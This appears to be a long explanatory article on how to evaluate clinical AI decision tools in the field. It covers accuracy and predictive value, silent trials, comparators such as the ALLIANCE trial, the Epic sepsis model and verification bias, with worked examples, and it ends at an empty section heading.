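# Field evaluation of AI decision tools in clinical care: how to measure diagnostic accuracy, workflow, engagement and patient outcomes

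## What a field study of a clinical AI tool measures

An AI decision tool is software that gives a clinician or a health service a finding, a risk score, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. A field study puts the tool into ordinary care and measures what changes. Testing the software on a prepared set of cases measures only how often its output is right. A correct output helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the action works, so a field study also has to track what clinicians do with the output and what happens to their patients.

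### Four kinds of tool

Image-reading tools search a scan or photograph for signs of disease or injury. When a patient comes to an urgent-care centre with a sore wrist, the nurse or doctor on duty reads the X-ray first, and the radiologist's definitive report may come days or weeks later. Software such as BoneView marks suspected fractures for the nurse or doctor. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assessed five products of this kind, and NICE's *The technologies* lists fewer missed fractures and fewer recalls to hospital among the hoped-for benefits.

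Risk alerts run continuously on the patient record. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, supplies one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its second version scores every emergency and hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and shows an alert once the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's count of 731 hospitals using it in August 2025.

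A language model can also check a clinician's plan. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult for this purpose, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. When the clinician finishes typing in a field such as diagnosis or medication, the model processes the record so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red shows a warning, for instance about an unnecessary antibiotic, that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

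Intake assistants gather information before a clinician meets the patient. For example, people who seek help from NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, may first chat with Limbic Access. It collects their symptoms and their scores on standard questionnaires for depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7), then writes a report for the professional who will assess them. About 40% of the programme's services use it, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. Under the programme's manual, staff should not settle on a description of the problem until a clinician has done a full assessment, so the assistant is used only before diagnosis.

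### From output to health

In all four cases, the tool improves health through the same steps. It produces an output, a clinician sees it and changes a decision, care changes, and the patient's course changes. Researchers have long described medical tests in a similar way. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) starts from Fryback and Thornbury's six-level hierarchy, which ranks evidence by how far along these steps it reaches. In that hierarchy, a test must change management (the treatments given and the further tests ordered) to improve health by guiding decisions, but a change in management does not guarantee better health.

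| Step | How it can fail | Measure that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produces an output | It misses a fracture or flags a healthy bone | Accuracy |
| A clinician sees it | The alert comes too late, or nobody opens it | Engagement: outputs opened, acknowledged, answered, and how fast |
| The clinician changes a decision | The clinician had the same plan already, or rejects the advice | Process outcome: errors in the plan, tests or drugs ordered |
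| Care changes | The order sits in a queue, or the patient declines | Workflow and process: treatment delivered, time taken |
| The patient's course changes | The treatment does not help this patient | Patient outcome: symptoms, admission, death |

Correct output may not change care if clinicians don't see it, don't follow it, or get it too late. The first version of AI Consult gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's reviewers also found many cases where the clinician did not follow correct, usable advice. Timing matters because an accurate sepsis alert may change nothing if it comes after the clinician has ordered antibiotics. Wong and colleagues compared the time of the sepsis score's alert with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture. For the cases the score caught,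 its median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across four health systems.

Rejected advice is harder to interpret because the clinician may have information the model lacks, or the patient may not want the treatment. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, therefore ask evaluators to record the reasons for rejection and judge whether the final decision was appropriate. An acceptance rate alone does not show whether clinicians rejected advice out of stubbornness or after careful judgment.

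Accurate diagnosis does not always improve patient outcomes. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* points out that a test with 99% accuracy may leave patients no better off if no effective treatment exists. Even where a treatment exists, the extra cases that a more sensitive test finds may differ from those in which the treatment was shown to work. Staub and colleagues give the example of breast MRI, which finds spots of cancer that conventional imaging misses. Some women then have more extensive surgery, and in 2012 it was unclear whether that surgery improved their health. Women with false positive findings had extra biopsies and sometimes lost more tissue than necessary.

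Not every tool has to have an effect at every step in the chain. If a tool is claimed to save time or money while keeping care as good as before, the study should find no important change in how patients are managed, and it must be large enough to rule one out. But a study that claims better health and measures only accuracy leaves four steps untested. The middle steps get particularly little attention. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review from September 2026, found verified workflow or process measures in only 13 records, 4.7% of those it covered.

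### Accuracy, and what an alert is worth

A field study measures diagnostic accuracy against a reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing the true diagnosis. For the fracture software, NICE uses the report of a consultant radiologist or reporting radiographer as the reference standard. The comparator, which is what the tool is compared with, is the urgent-care clinician reading the X-ray unaided.

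For some conditions, the reference standard is partly the researchers' choice. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by a published set of criteria called Sepsis-3. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used the same criteria in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a study of the same Epic model at three hospitals around Boston. But Wong's team measured organ failure with a full clinical score, while Tuttle's team used a shorter bedside version, so the same patient could count as having sepsis in one study and not in the other.

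Once the reference standard is fixed, sensitivity and specificity describe the tool's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. A clinician looking at an alert also wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients and 30 of them (3%) have sepsis. The alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 24 of the 30 patients with sepsis (80%) and 97 of the 970 without it (10%).

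| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 97 | 121 |
| No alert | 6 | 873 | 879 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 24 divided by 121, or about 20%. Four out of five alerts are false, from a tool whose two headline figures are 80% and 90%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

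where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Because the healthy group is so much larger, specificity does most of the work. Raising sensitivity from 80% to a perfect 100% would lift the positive predictive value only to 24%. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would lift it to 33%. And if the same tool ran on a ward where 30% of patients had sepsis, 77% of its alerts would be true.

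If anything, the example overstates the tool's performance. Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one, where 3.3% of hospital stays involved sepsis. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity and found positive predictive values between 13% and 26%.

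Those figures count each hospital stay once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and clinicians see alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this count, the positive predictive value fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Any report of accuracy for a repeating alert needs to state what was counted, such as hospital stays or hourly predictions.

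Sensitivity and specificity can vary between patient groups. Textbooks usually treat them as fixed properties of a test and say that only the predictive values change with how common the disease is. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does this too, but acknowledges that the reality is more complicated. In the Boston data, sensitivity was 35% and specificity 99% in patients under 34, compared with 67% and 68% in those over 69. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, yet the positive predictive value was lower (14% against 23%). Figures from one hospital's patients may therefore not carry over to another's, even if the software is identical.

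All these percentages also have sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated studies, would contain the true value 95% of the time. In the worked example, only 30 of the 1,000 admissions had sepsis, so the estimated sensitivity of 80%, the share of sepsis cases the tool catches, has a wide interval, from about 63% to 90%. The specificity is estimated from the other 970, and its interval is narrower, roughly 88% to 92%.

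### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers can test a tool in four settings, and the setting limits which steps of the chain they can observe.

Testing a tool on stored data costs the least. The team runs the finished model on old records or images and compares the output with the known diagnosis. This can show whether accuracy holds up in other hospitals, on other scanners or in later years. It can also overstate accuracy, depending on which records the team kept. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for middle-ear disease, describes a study that dropped 152 of 1,632 records for reasons ranging from blurred focus to disease that readers could not tell apart. Clear cases are easier to label, but clinicians would want help with the unclear ones. Chung and colleagues say that nobody has yet established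 how often such exclusions matter.

In written-case studies, clinicians read a description of a patient and make a plan with or without the tool, and researchers score the plan. Everyone sees the same patients and the right answer can be agreed in advance, so this is a good way to find out whether advice can change a decision. However, the decisions are hypothetical. No other patients are waiting, the description already contains the relevant facts, and nobody gets hurt. Staub and colleagues raise a related worry about studies that record a doctor's plan before and after a real test result. Because doctors may be less cautious with a plan they know they can revise, Staub and colleagues rank evidence on actual management above evidence on planned management.

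In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patient data, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, explains that this can show what stored data can't, including whether inputs arrive reliably, whether delays make the tool impractical, and how many alerts it would fire. The Boston sepsis study worked this way. Because a silent trial doesn't affect care, accuracy is the only step it can measure, and many teams measure even that incompletely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all of them reported technical scores, but far fewer checked the output against clinical truth established on site.

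Only live use lets researchers observe the whole chain, but once clinicians act on the output, the tool alters the results used to score it. Suppose that prompt treatment stops 8 of the 24 patients with true alerts in the worked example from ever meeting the criteria for sepsis. The records would then show 16 true alerts and 105 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall from 20% to 13% because the alert worked. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, warn that a hospital could mistake this for a decline in the model's performance. Acting on alerts can also inflate the measured accuracy. The sepsis criteria in the Epic studies include orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help to create the diagnosis it predicted.

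For these reasons, the central question in live use is causal: what would have happened to these patients without the tool? Answering it requires a comparison group, which can mislead. If the clinicians who choose to switch the tool on are also more experienced, their patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the tool. Experience is then a confounder, meaning a cause of the outcome that also differs between the groups. Randomisation lets chance decide who gets the tool, so confounders, including unknown ones, tend to balance out as the sample grows. Some chance imbalance remains, and the confidence interval around the difference between the groups expresses how large it could plausibly be.

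Deploying an AI tool in clinical care does not oblige anyone to measure patient outcomes. Jain and colleagues found ten eligible studies of AI tools in routine primary care, published up to the end of 2025, two of which assessed outcomes that matter directly to patients. The studies' investigators rarely planned to measure harms such as false positives, misplaced reassurance and the burden of alerts.

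## Deciding the claim, the comparison and the readiness of the tool

Before enrolling the first patient, a team that wants to measure an AI tool's effect on patients' health must write down what the tool should improve, for whom, and compared with what alternative. The team must also have checked by then that the software works on the hospital's own data, because a trial of a tool that can't read its inputs wastes everyone's time.

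### The claim in one sentence

A usable claim specifies the patients, the person who uses the tool, the decision it should change, the comparator, the measure and its timing. For the fracture software, the claim could be that, among adults who come to urgent care with a suspected wrist fracture, nurses and doctors who see the software's marks will send home fewer people with a missed fracture than colleagues who read the X-ray unaided. The team would count misses against the radiologist's report within 30 days. A claim that "the software improves fracture detection" leaves out the user, the comparator and the date, so a vendor could defend it with almost any result.

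The sentence changes with the job the tool does, even if the software stays the same.

| Role of the X-ray software | Claim | Comparator | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a reader | The software alone misses no more fractures than the clinician, within a margin fixed in advance | The clinician it would replace | Nobody is left to catch its errors |
| Sorts cases | Patients with fractures get the radiologist's report sooner | Reports in order of arrival | A fracture the software misses goes to the back of the queue |
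| Second reader | Clinicians with the software miss fewer fractures | Clinicians without it | A clinician abandons a correct reading because of a wrong mark |
| Safety net | Patients sent home with a missed fracture come back sooner | The wait for the routine report | Staff spend hours on false alarms |

Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, similarly organise the testing of diagnostic AI by its use in screening, triage, second reading or confirmatory testing. The tool's role also affects how often its marks are right. Suppose 1,000 people have X-rays, 200 of them have a fracture, and clinicians miss 20 of those but never call a healthy bone broken. The software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. As a second reader of all 1,000 X-rays, it marks 180 real fractures and 80 healthy bones, so 69% of its marks are right. As a safety net, it checks only the 820 X-rays that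 clinicians called normal. It marks 18 of the 20 missed fractures and the same 80 healthy bones, so only 18% of its marks are right. Even 18% is likely too high, since the fractures people miss are probably harder for software as well.

The claim also has to specify when in a patient's care the tool will be used. A sepsis score can appear accurate because it uses tests that doctors order only once they already suspect sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that if a model mainly ranks patients after that point, hospitals should not use it to find patients earlier. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.89 for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that a tool gives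 a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. When the researchers kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use in suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell to 0.75. Cutting off the scores at the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no such difference, so the result depends on which sign of suspicion the team picks. The claim that a tool warns doctors about patients they do not yet suspect is therefore stronger than the claim that it predicts sepsis, and it needs its own test.

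### Compared with what?

The comparator should be whatever would happen if the hospital did not adopt the tool. Many studies instead compare clinicians using the tool with the same clinicians a few minutes earlier, working without any help.

Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues ran a trial in 2026, called ALLIANCE, that makes it possible to see exactly how much this matters. They gave 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway three rheumatology cases, all from published case reports, and asked for up to three possible diagnoses each time. Chance decided who could use Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. This was a test on written cases, not live care, and according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatologists. Everyone answered first without help and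 then again with their assigned resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results for both groups:

| | First choice correct, before | First choice correct, after | Change | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | +11.1 points | 94 seconds |
| Ordinary resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | +11.7 points | 206 seconds |

A before-and-after study of the Prof. Valmed group alone would have suggested that the tool raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, but the doctors who looked things up in the usual way gained just as much. The percentages fit 42 doctors in one group and 40 in the other, each with three cases, which would mean that both groups went from 28 correct answers to 42. As far as anyone can tell from this trial, the doctors improved because they had a second attempt at each case with something to consult.

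ALLIANCE was too imprecise to show whether the tool affects accuracy. After help, accuracy was 1.7 points higher in the group using ordinary resources. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats every answer as independent, runs from about 14 points worse with the tool to 10 points better. The tool group did need less than half the time, but calling the tool "faster and just as accurate" requires evidence that its accuracy is not worse, and these data can't rule out a large loss. The study also used only three cases, and a different three might have suited the tool better or worse.

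The choice of control group needs the same care. In the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, the control doctors could use any resource except language models. The trial therefore tests whether Prof. Valmed beats search engines and reference works. If a hospital's doctors already use a general chatbot for hard cases, a manager deciding whether to pay for a certified product needs to know whether it beats the chatbot, but ALLIANCE does not include that comparison.

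Other trials with a similar control group have found gains. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. In the 70-clinician trial in *Tool to teammate*, clinicians who used conventional resources reached 75% accuracy. Those who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own reached 85%, and those who saw it afterwards reached 82%. Neither of these two figures differed statistically from the accuracy of the AI alone. In ALLIANCE, too, Prof. Valmed alone put the right disease first in 33.3% of attempts, the same share as the doctors who used it. So if the claim is that clinician and tool do better together, the study also needs to score the tool alone to show whether the clinicians added anything.

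Sometimes the alternative is an older tool. When four American health systems switched to the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the first version kept running with its scores hidden, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's.

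### The Epic sepsis model as a warning

The first version of that model is the standard example of why a hospital should test a tool on its own patients. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer on patients the model had not learned from. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the evaluation. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed about two of every three patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false.

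Later work found mixed results. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations of the first version with AUROCs from 0.47, which is below chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers at three universities found the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. A 2026 review by a team at Northwell Health, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, covered several Epic models and found lower and more variable accuracy than the company had reported. TechTarget reports an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

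Epic responded with a second version, which each hospital can train on its own records. Wong and colleagues found that it performed better across their four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. More than 100 organisations were still running the old version in August 2025.

Some models perform well at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, in the emergency departments of a community health system and found AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 across 205,005 visits. A hospital can't know beforehand whether a model will perform well there, as Sepsis Watch did, or poorly, as in Michigan.

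### Running the tool in silence

A silent trial tests the tool on live patients while its output is hidden. The description in *STEP* (2026), a silent-trial system for digital pathology, adds that the software is "frozen", meaning that the team fixes it beforehand and does not change it during the trial. Dutta and colleagues ran a trial this way across the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. They trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 local visits from the year before, then stored its scores for every adult patient for over five months. The version, training settings and calibration stayed the same throughout.

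Checking the inputs comes first, since everything else depends on them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian model that reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts which ones will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images from the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney and so had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. The team noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then found that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

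Clinicians would not have thought to ask about file formats. The team then retrained the model on the old and new images and tested it on a second batch of silent-phase patients, where the AUROC was 0.91. The second batch was necessary because a team that has used silent-phase data to repair a tool can't use the same data to test whether the repair will work for new patients.

Missing inputs can also reduce the number of patients a tool can help. Epic recommends discarding the second version's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour, and these patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at the four health systems. A hospital with many such patients gets a much smaller benefit than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

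A tool's overall accuracy can hide weaker performance in some subgroups. In Dutta's data, 68% of visits were to the emergency department and ended with the patient going home. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to tell apart from very sick people. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, who are the ones a ward nurse will get alerts about. It also depended on the definition of sepsis, and was 0.85 under one common definition and 0.94 under another. In small subgroups, the estimates are imprecise. One racial category had 36 sepsis cases in 2,268 visits, so the confidence interval for its sensitivity is about as wide as in the earlier example with 30 cases. With so few cases, a finding of "no difference between groups" is very weak evidence that the tool is equally accurate for each group.

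An evaluation needs to time the whole route, from when a nurse records a value to when a score would appear on a screen. At one of Dutta's thresholds, the median alert came 3.4 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria, but a quarter of the correct alerts came less than an hour before. A half-hour lag in the laboratory feed would use up most of the warning time for those alerts. Kwong and colleagues also timed their tool, from opening the application to getting a result, because a clinic visit is short.

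The team should then turn the error rates into a workload. At that threshold, a score of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of everyone else. Over 198,494 visits in 168 days, that comes to roughly 42,000 flagged visits, or 250 a day. Spread evenly over nine hospitals, that is about nine newly flagged patients per hospital in each eight-hour shift, one of whom has sepsis. The big hospitals would see far more, and this counts each patient only once. Wong and colleagues also simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one. A silent trial is a good place to test such rules because a bad rule won't harm anyone.

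Drift is a change in performance over time, for example because a laboratory changes its equipment or a different mix of patients arrives. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC week by week and found no drift, but their data run only from March to August and don't show how the tool would perform during a winter of respiratory infections. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly checks of a model at a London children's hospital over half a year. The 1,052 admissions, about 175 a month, were enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a slow decline.

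All of this is only useful if the team decides in advance what result would make it stop. After six months of work there is a strong temptation to find any result acceptable. Kwong's clinicians set a target of 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful, and the team fixed the cut-off score before looking at the silent data. A threshold from another hospital won't do. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong's four health systems needed cut-off scores of 14, 29, 35 and 37 on the same 100-point scale. For a sepsis alert, a hospital might write down something like this (the numbers are illustrative):

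| Check | Go if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients who get a score | 95% or more | Under 85% |
| Sensitivity, lower end of the confidence interval | Above 70% | Below 60% |
| Sensitivity in any subgroup with 100 or more cases | Within 5 points of the overall figure | More than 15 points below it |
| Newly flagged patients per ward and shift | 2 or fewer | More than 5 |
| Time from new result to score | Under 15 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

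A result between the two columns means repair the tool and run another silent period on new patients.

Chatbots are hard to test silently, because someone has to type the question. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes a study at Singapore General Hospital in which five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before putting the question to the chatbot. This is a sensible compromise, but the test isn't fully silent, because a nurse who has read twenty good answers may decide the next case differently before asking.

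There is no agreed standard for this yet. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that CANAIRI, an international project, is writing guidance, and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. In the meantime, approval can be fairly light. For example, the hospitals in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS study, ran their X-ray software as a service evaluation with its outputs hidden, and used the results to choose its settings and prepare the safety documents. The plan should also state what happens if a researcher sees from a hidden output that someone has missed a dangerous finding in a patient who is still in the building.

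### What silence cannot show

Because a silent trial hides alerts from staff, a hospital can't use it to learn whether nurses will open the alerts, believe them or still be reading them in month four, or how many healthy patients will get antibiotics because of them.

The lead time is the figure most likely to mislead. If a tool gives three hours' warning in a silent trial, somebody could have acted in that time, but the warning would not have helped if the ward had no free nurse.

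Silent trials and other tests of the software alone also can't measure over-reliance. ALLIANCE gives some indication of its size. Before using Prof. Valmed, doctors were on average 39% confident in their diagnoses and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time. The control doctors showed the same pattern, so the tool may not be the cause. But ALLIANCE also found substantial over-reliance among the doctors who had the AI, who seldom ignored its good advice.

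### The first live patients

The next stage is a small live study in which a few clinicians see the tool's output and a team monitors its use closely. DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline for this stage. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) places it alongside SPIRIT-AI, for the protocols of full trials, and CONSORT-AI, for their reports. DECIDE-AI asks researchers to describe the clinical setting, the users, the workflow, how people and the system interact, and the safety problems they observed. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 review, includes usability, overrides, cases where the model declines to answer, and automation bias (accepting a machine's output without checking it) in its list for this phase. DECIDE-AI governs what researchers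 report, so a study can follow it fully and still have no evidence that patients benefit.

Most of the work is logging, for every output, the software version, the inputs the tool received, what appeared on the screen and when, what the clinician did, the reason for any override, and the final decision. The team also needs to record the cause of each error, because a wrong recommendation caused by a missing potassium result needs a different fix from one based on a complete record. An override log covers only disagreements, so it misses the dangerous cases, in which the clinician accepted a wrong recommendation. To find these, the team needs to have someone review a random sample of accepted recommendations.

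A small phase can catch common problems but not rare ones. If a serious error occurs with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing none in n uses is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so after 300 uses with no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. In a clinic that uses the tool 200 times a day, that rate would mean an average of two serious errors daily. Any report that a tool had no safety problems should therefore include the number of uses.

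The tool may change during the study. A vendor may update a language model every few months, and the hospital may change the prompt when doctors complain. According to *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology*, a 2026 paper, any change to the model, prompts, knowledge sources, interface or permissions should lead the team to consider validating the tool again. Kwong's file formats suggest adding the data feed to that list.

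Freezing the whole tool for the length of the study is preferable because the results then apply to one identifiable product, but that product may be out of date or withdrawn by its vendor before the paper is published. If a team can't freeze the tool or doesn't want to, it should log the date and content of every change, run a fixed set of saved cases through each new version before clinicians see it, and report the results by version. A team can't defend a study of a chatbot if nobody recorded which model was answering.

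The last step before collecting data is preregistration, which means recording the claim, the comparator, the main outcome, the sample size, the software version and the cut-off score on a public registry. ALLIANCE shows why the main outcome has to be on that list. Its primary measure was whether the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, and the tool group did slightly worse on it. If the measure had been whether any of the doctor's three diagnoses was right, the tool group would have led by 49.2% to 39.2%, though that difference was not statistically significant. A vendor free to choose its measure afterwards could have reported that lead or the halved time per case instead. If a tool has no effect and a study tests ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will reach the usual 5% significance level by luck.

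## Measuring diagnostic accuracy when not every patient gets the definitive test

Once a tool runs reliably on live data, a team can measure how often it is right about the patients it is meant for. The team compares the tool's result for each patient with a reference standard, which is often a biopsy, a scan or a specialist's review. Few clinics can provide the reference standard for every patient, and doctors order it mainly for people who look ill or whom a test has flagged. A study that leaves out patients who didn't get the reference standard can make a mediocre tool look excellent.

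### Whose verdict to score

A team can measure the accuracy of the tool alone, clinicians alone, or clinicians using the tool. If the tool will replace a clinician's reading, its own accuracy matters most. If it will advise the clinician, the team should compare clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study in Britain's National Health Service, compared Google's mammography software, working alone, with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 stored mammograms. The software caught 54.1% of cancers and the radiologist 43.7%, but the software's specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). In a simulation where the software replaced the second radiologist, reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. Such a simulation has to assume how the remaining radiologist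 would treat the software's opinion, and only live use can test that assumption.

Both sensitivities look low partly because the reference standard was any cancer found during 39 months of follow-up. Some of those tumours were probably not yet present, or not visible, when the women had their mammograms. A study with a shorter follow-up would report higher sensitivity for the same readers, so figures from different screening studies are hard to compare.

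The NHS study was paired: the same patients got both verdicts. Pairing makes the comparison much more precise by removing the differences between patients. Suppose 200 patients have a disease. Clinicians catch 140 of them unaided (70%) and 156 with a tool (78%), because the tool helps them catch 24 more cases but leads them to miss 8 they had caught unaided. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gain runs from about 3 to 13 points. If two separate groups of 200 such patients gave the same 70% and 78%, the interval would run from slightly below zero to 17 points, even with twice as many patients with the disease.

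Pairing is difficult when the same clinician reads both with and without AI, because clinicians can't forget the AI's mark on an X-ray once they have seen it. If they always read unaided first, the second reading benefits from being a second attempt, as the gains in both groups of the ALLIANCE trial suggest. One solution is to use separate readers. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination the AI scored above a preset risk threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The researchers could therefore count what each reader added for the same women.

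Separate groups are necessary for studying what happens to patients after the software gives its result. If a woman has a tumour removed because the software marked it, nobody can observe whether it would have caused symptoms a year later. Finding that out requires a second, randomised group of women whose mammograms are read without the software.

Whichever design a team picks, it can't measure clinicians' accuracy against a diagnosis they made themselves. Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, gave four AI systems the records of 200 breathless patients at an Athens hospital. The reference standard was the treating physicians' final diagnosis, and no independent committee checked it. The physicians' diagnoses were therefore correct by definition, and for diagnosis the study could measure only how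 often the software agreed with them.

### Verification bias in numbers

Verification bias occurs when a patient's chance of getting the definitive test depends on the tool's result. According to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, the usual reasons for not testing everyone are that the test may be invasive or expensive, and that giving it to people who seem healthy may be unethical.

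Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease, and a tool with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 95%. With a definitive test for every patient, the results would be:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,310 | 9,370 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The hospital can't afford that. It tests all 630 flagged patients and a random 10% of the others, which is 937 people. On average, those 937 include 6 of the 60 missed cases. The study's own table then looks like this:

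| | Disease | No disease | Total tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 490 | 630 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total tested | 146 | 1,421 | 1,567 |

If the team calculates accuracy from the tested patients alone, sensitivity is 140 ÷ 146, or 96%, and specificity is 931 ÷ 1,421, or 66%. The true figures are 70% and 95%. The calculation leaves out nine in ten missed cases, which makes sensitivity too high, and nine in ten correctly cleared patients, which makes specificity too low. The positive predictive value is still right, at 140 ÷ 630 or 22%, because every flagged patient had the test. A team that can test only flagged patients can therefore report the positive predictive value, but it has no basis for reporting sensitivity.

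The repair is simple arithmetic. Each tested patient from the unflagged group stands for ten, so the team multiplies both numbers in that row by ten. This gives 60 missed cases and 9,310 correctly cleared patients, and with them the true 70% and 95%. In general:

estimated sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + w × missed cases found)

where w is the number of unflagged patients divided by the number of them tested. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out this design for software that searches health records, with a clinician's review of the chart as the definitive test. They applied it to an algorithm that detects breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, and planned to review between 125 and 175 of the charts it had not flagged, depending on the outcome.

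### When the weighting fails

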